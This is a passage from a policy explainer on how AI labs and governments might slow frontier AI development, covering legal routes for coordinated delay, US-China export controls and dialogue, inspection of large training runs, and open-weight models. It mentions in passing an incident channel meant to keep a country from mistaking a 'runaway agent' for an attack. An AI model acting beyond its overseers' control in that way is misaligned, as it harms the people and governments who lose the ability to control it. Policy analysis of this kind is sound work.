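Each lab can still decide independently to slow down, even after reading about another's delay. Labs can also jointly ask Congress for a law, since American courts protect petitions to the government. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic supplies. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would cover an agreement to develop something more slowly.

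### The United States and China

An American law would not slow Chinese labs, and Trump has used the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules. Amodei proposes lengthening the American lead so that labs can slow down and still be ahead. He wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres. If such measures extended the lead from six months to twelve, a six-week delay would use up an eighth of it instead of a quarter. But the same measures could make China less willing to cooperate, and any slowdown longer than the lead would require its cooperation.

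The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and further talks, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported at the time that the next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the incident channel, which could keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway agent for a deliberate attack but doesn't limit what either country trains.

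A real limit would require each side to be able to check on the other. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" (Cuthbertson, 2023, *ChatGPT creator says AI 'superintelligence' is impossible to stop*). That may be true of a permanent ban, since the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. A temporary limit on the largest training runs would need less surveillance, because runs of that size are hard to hide. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. Inspecting data centres would be harder than counting missiles, because a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

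### Open-weight models

Even if every lab with a closed model slowed down, anyone could keep using and modifying the open-weight models already public. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that an outside supervisor would have no place to exercise oversight, because no single company controls such a model after its release.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones on general benchmarks. If that is still true, blocking a closed model would keep its abilities from the public for roughly three months, unless open-weight developers slowed down too. The gap can be wider for particular skills, as the July tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability suggested.

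Open-weight developers might slow down somewhat without being told to if the leading developers released new models less often. Some train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a method called distillation, and others copy published techniques, so they would have less to copy. Amodei wants stricter measures against distillation, which would widen the gap between these developers and the leaders further. Neither slower releases nor such measures would stop a developer that makes its own discoveries, and several of the strongest open-weight developers are in China, where an American law would not bind them.

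A few months are still useful for some purposes. Anthropic used the limited release of Mythos to give organisations time to repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Defenders can fix many flaws in three months, but nobody expects to solve alignment in that time.
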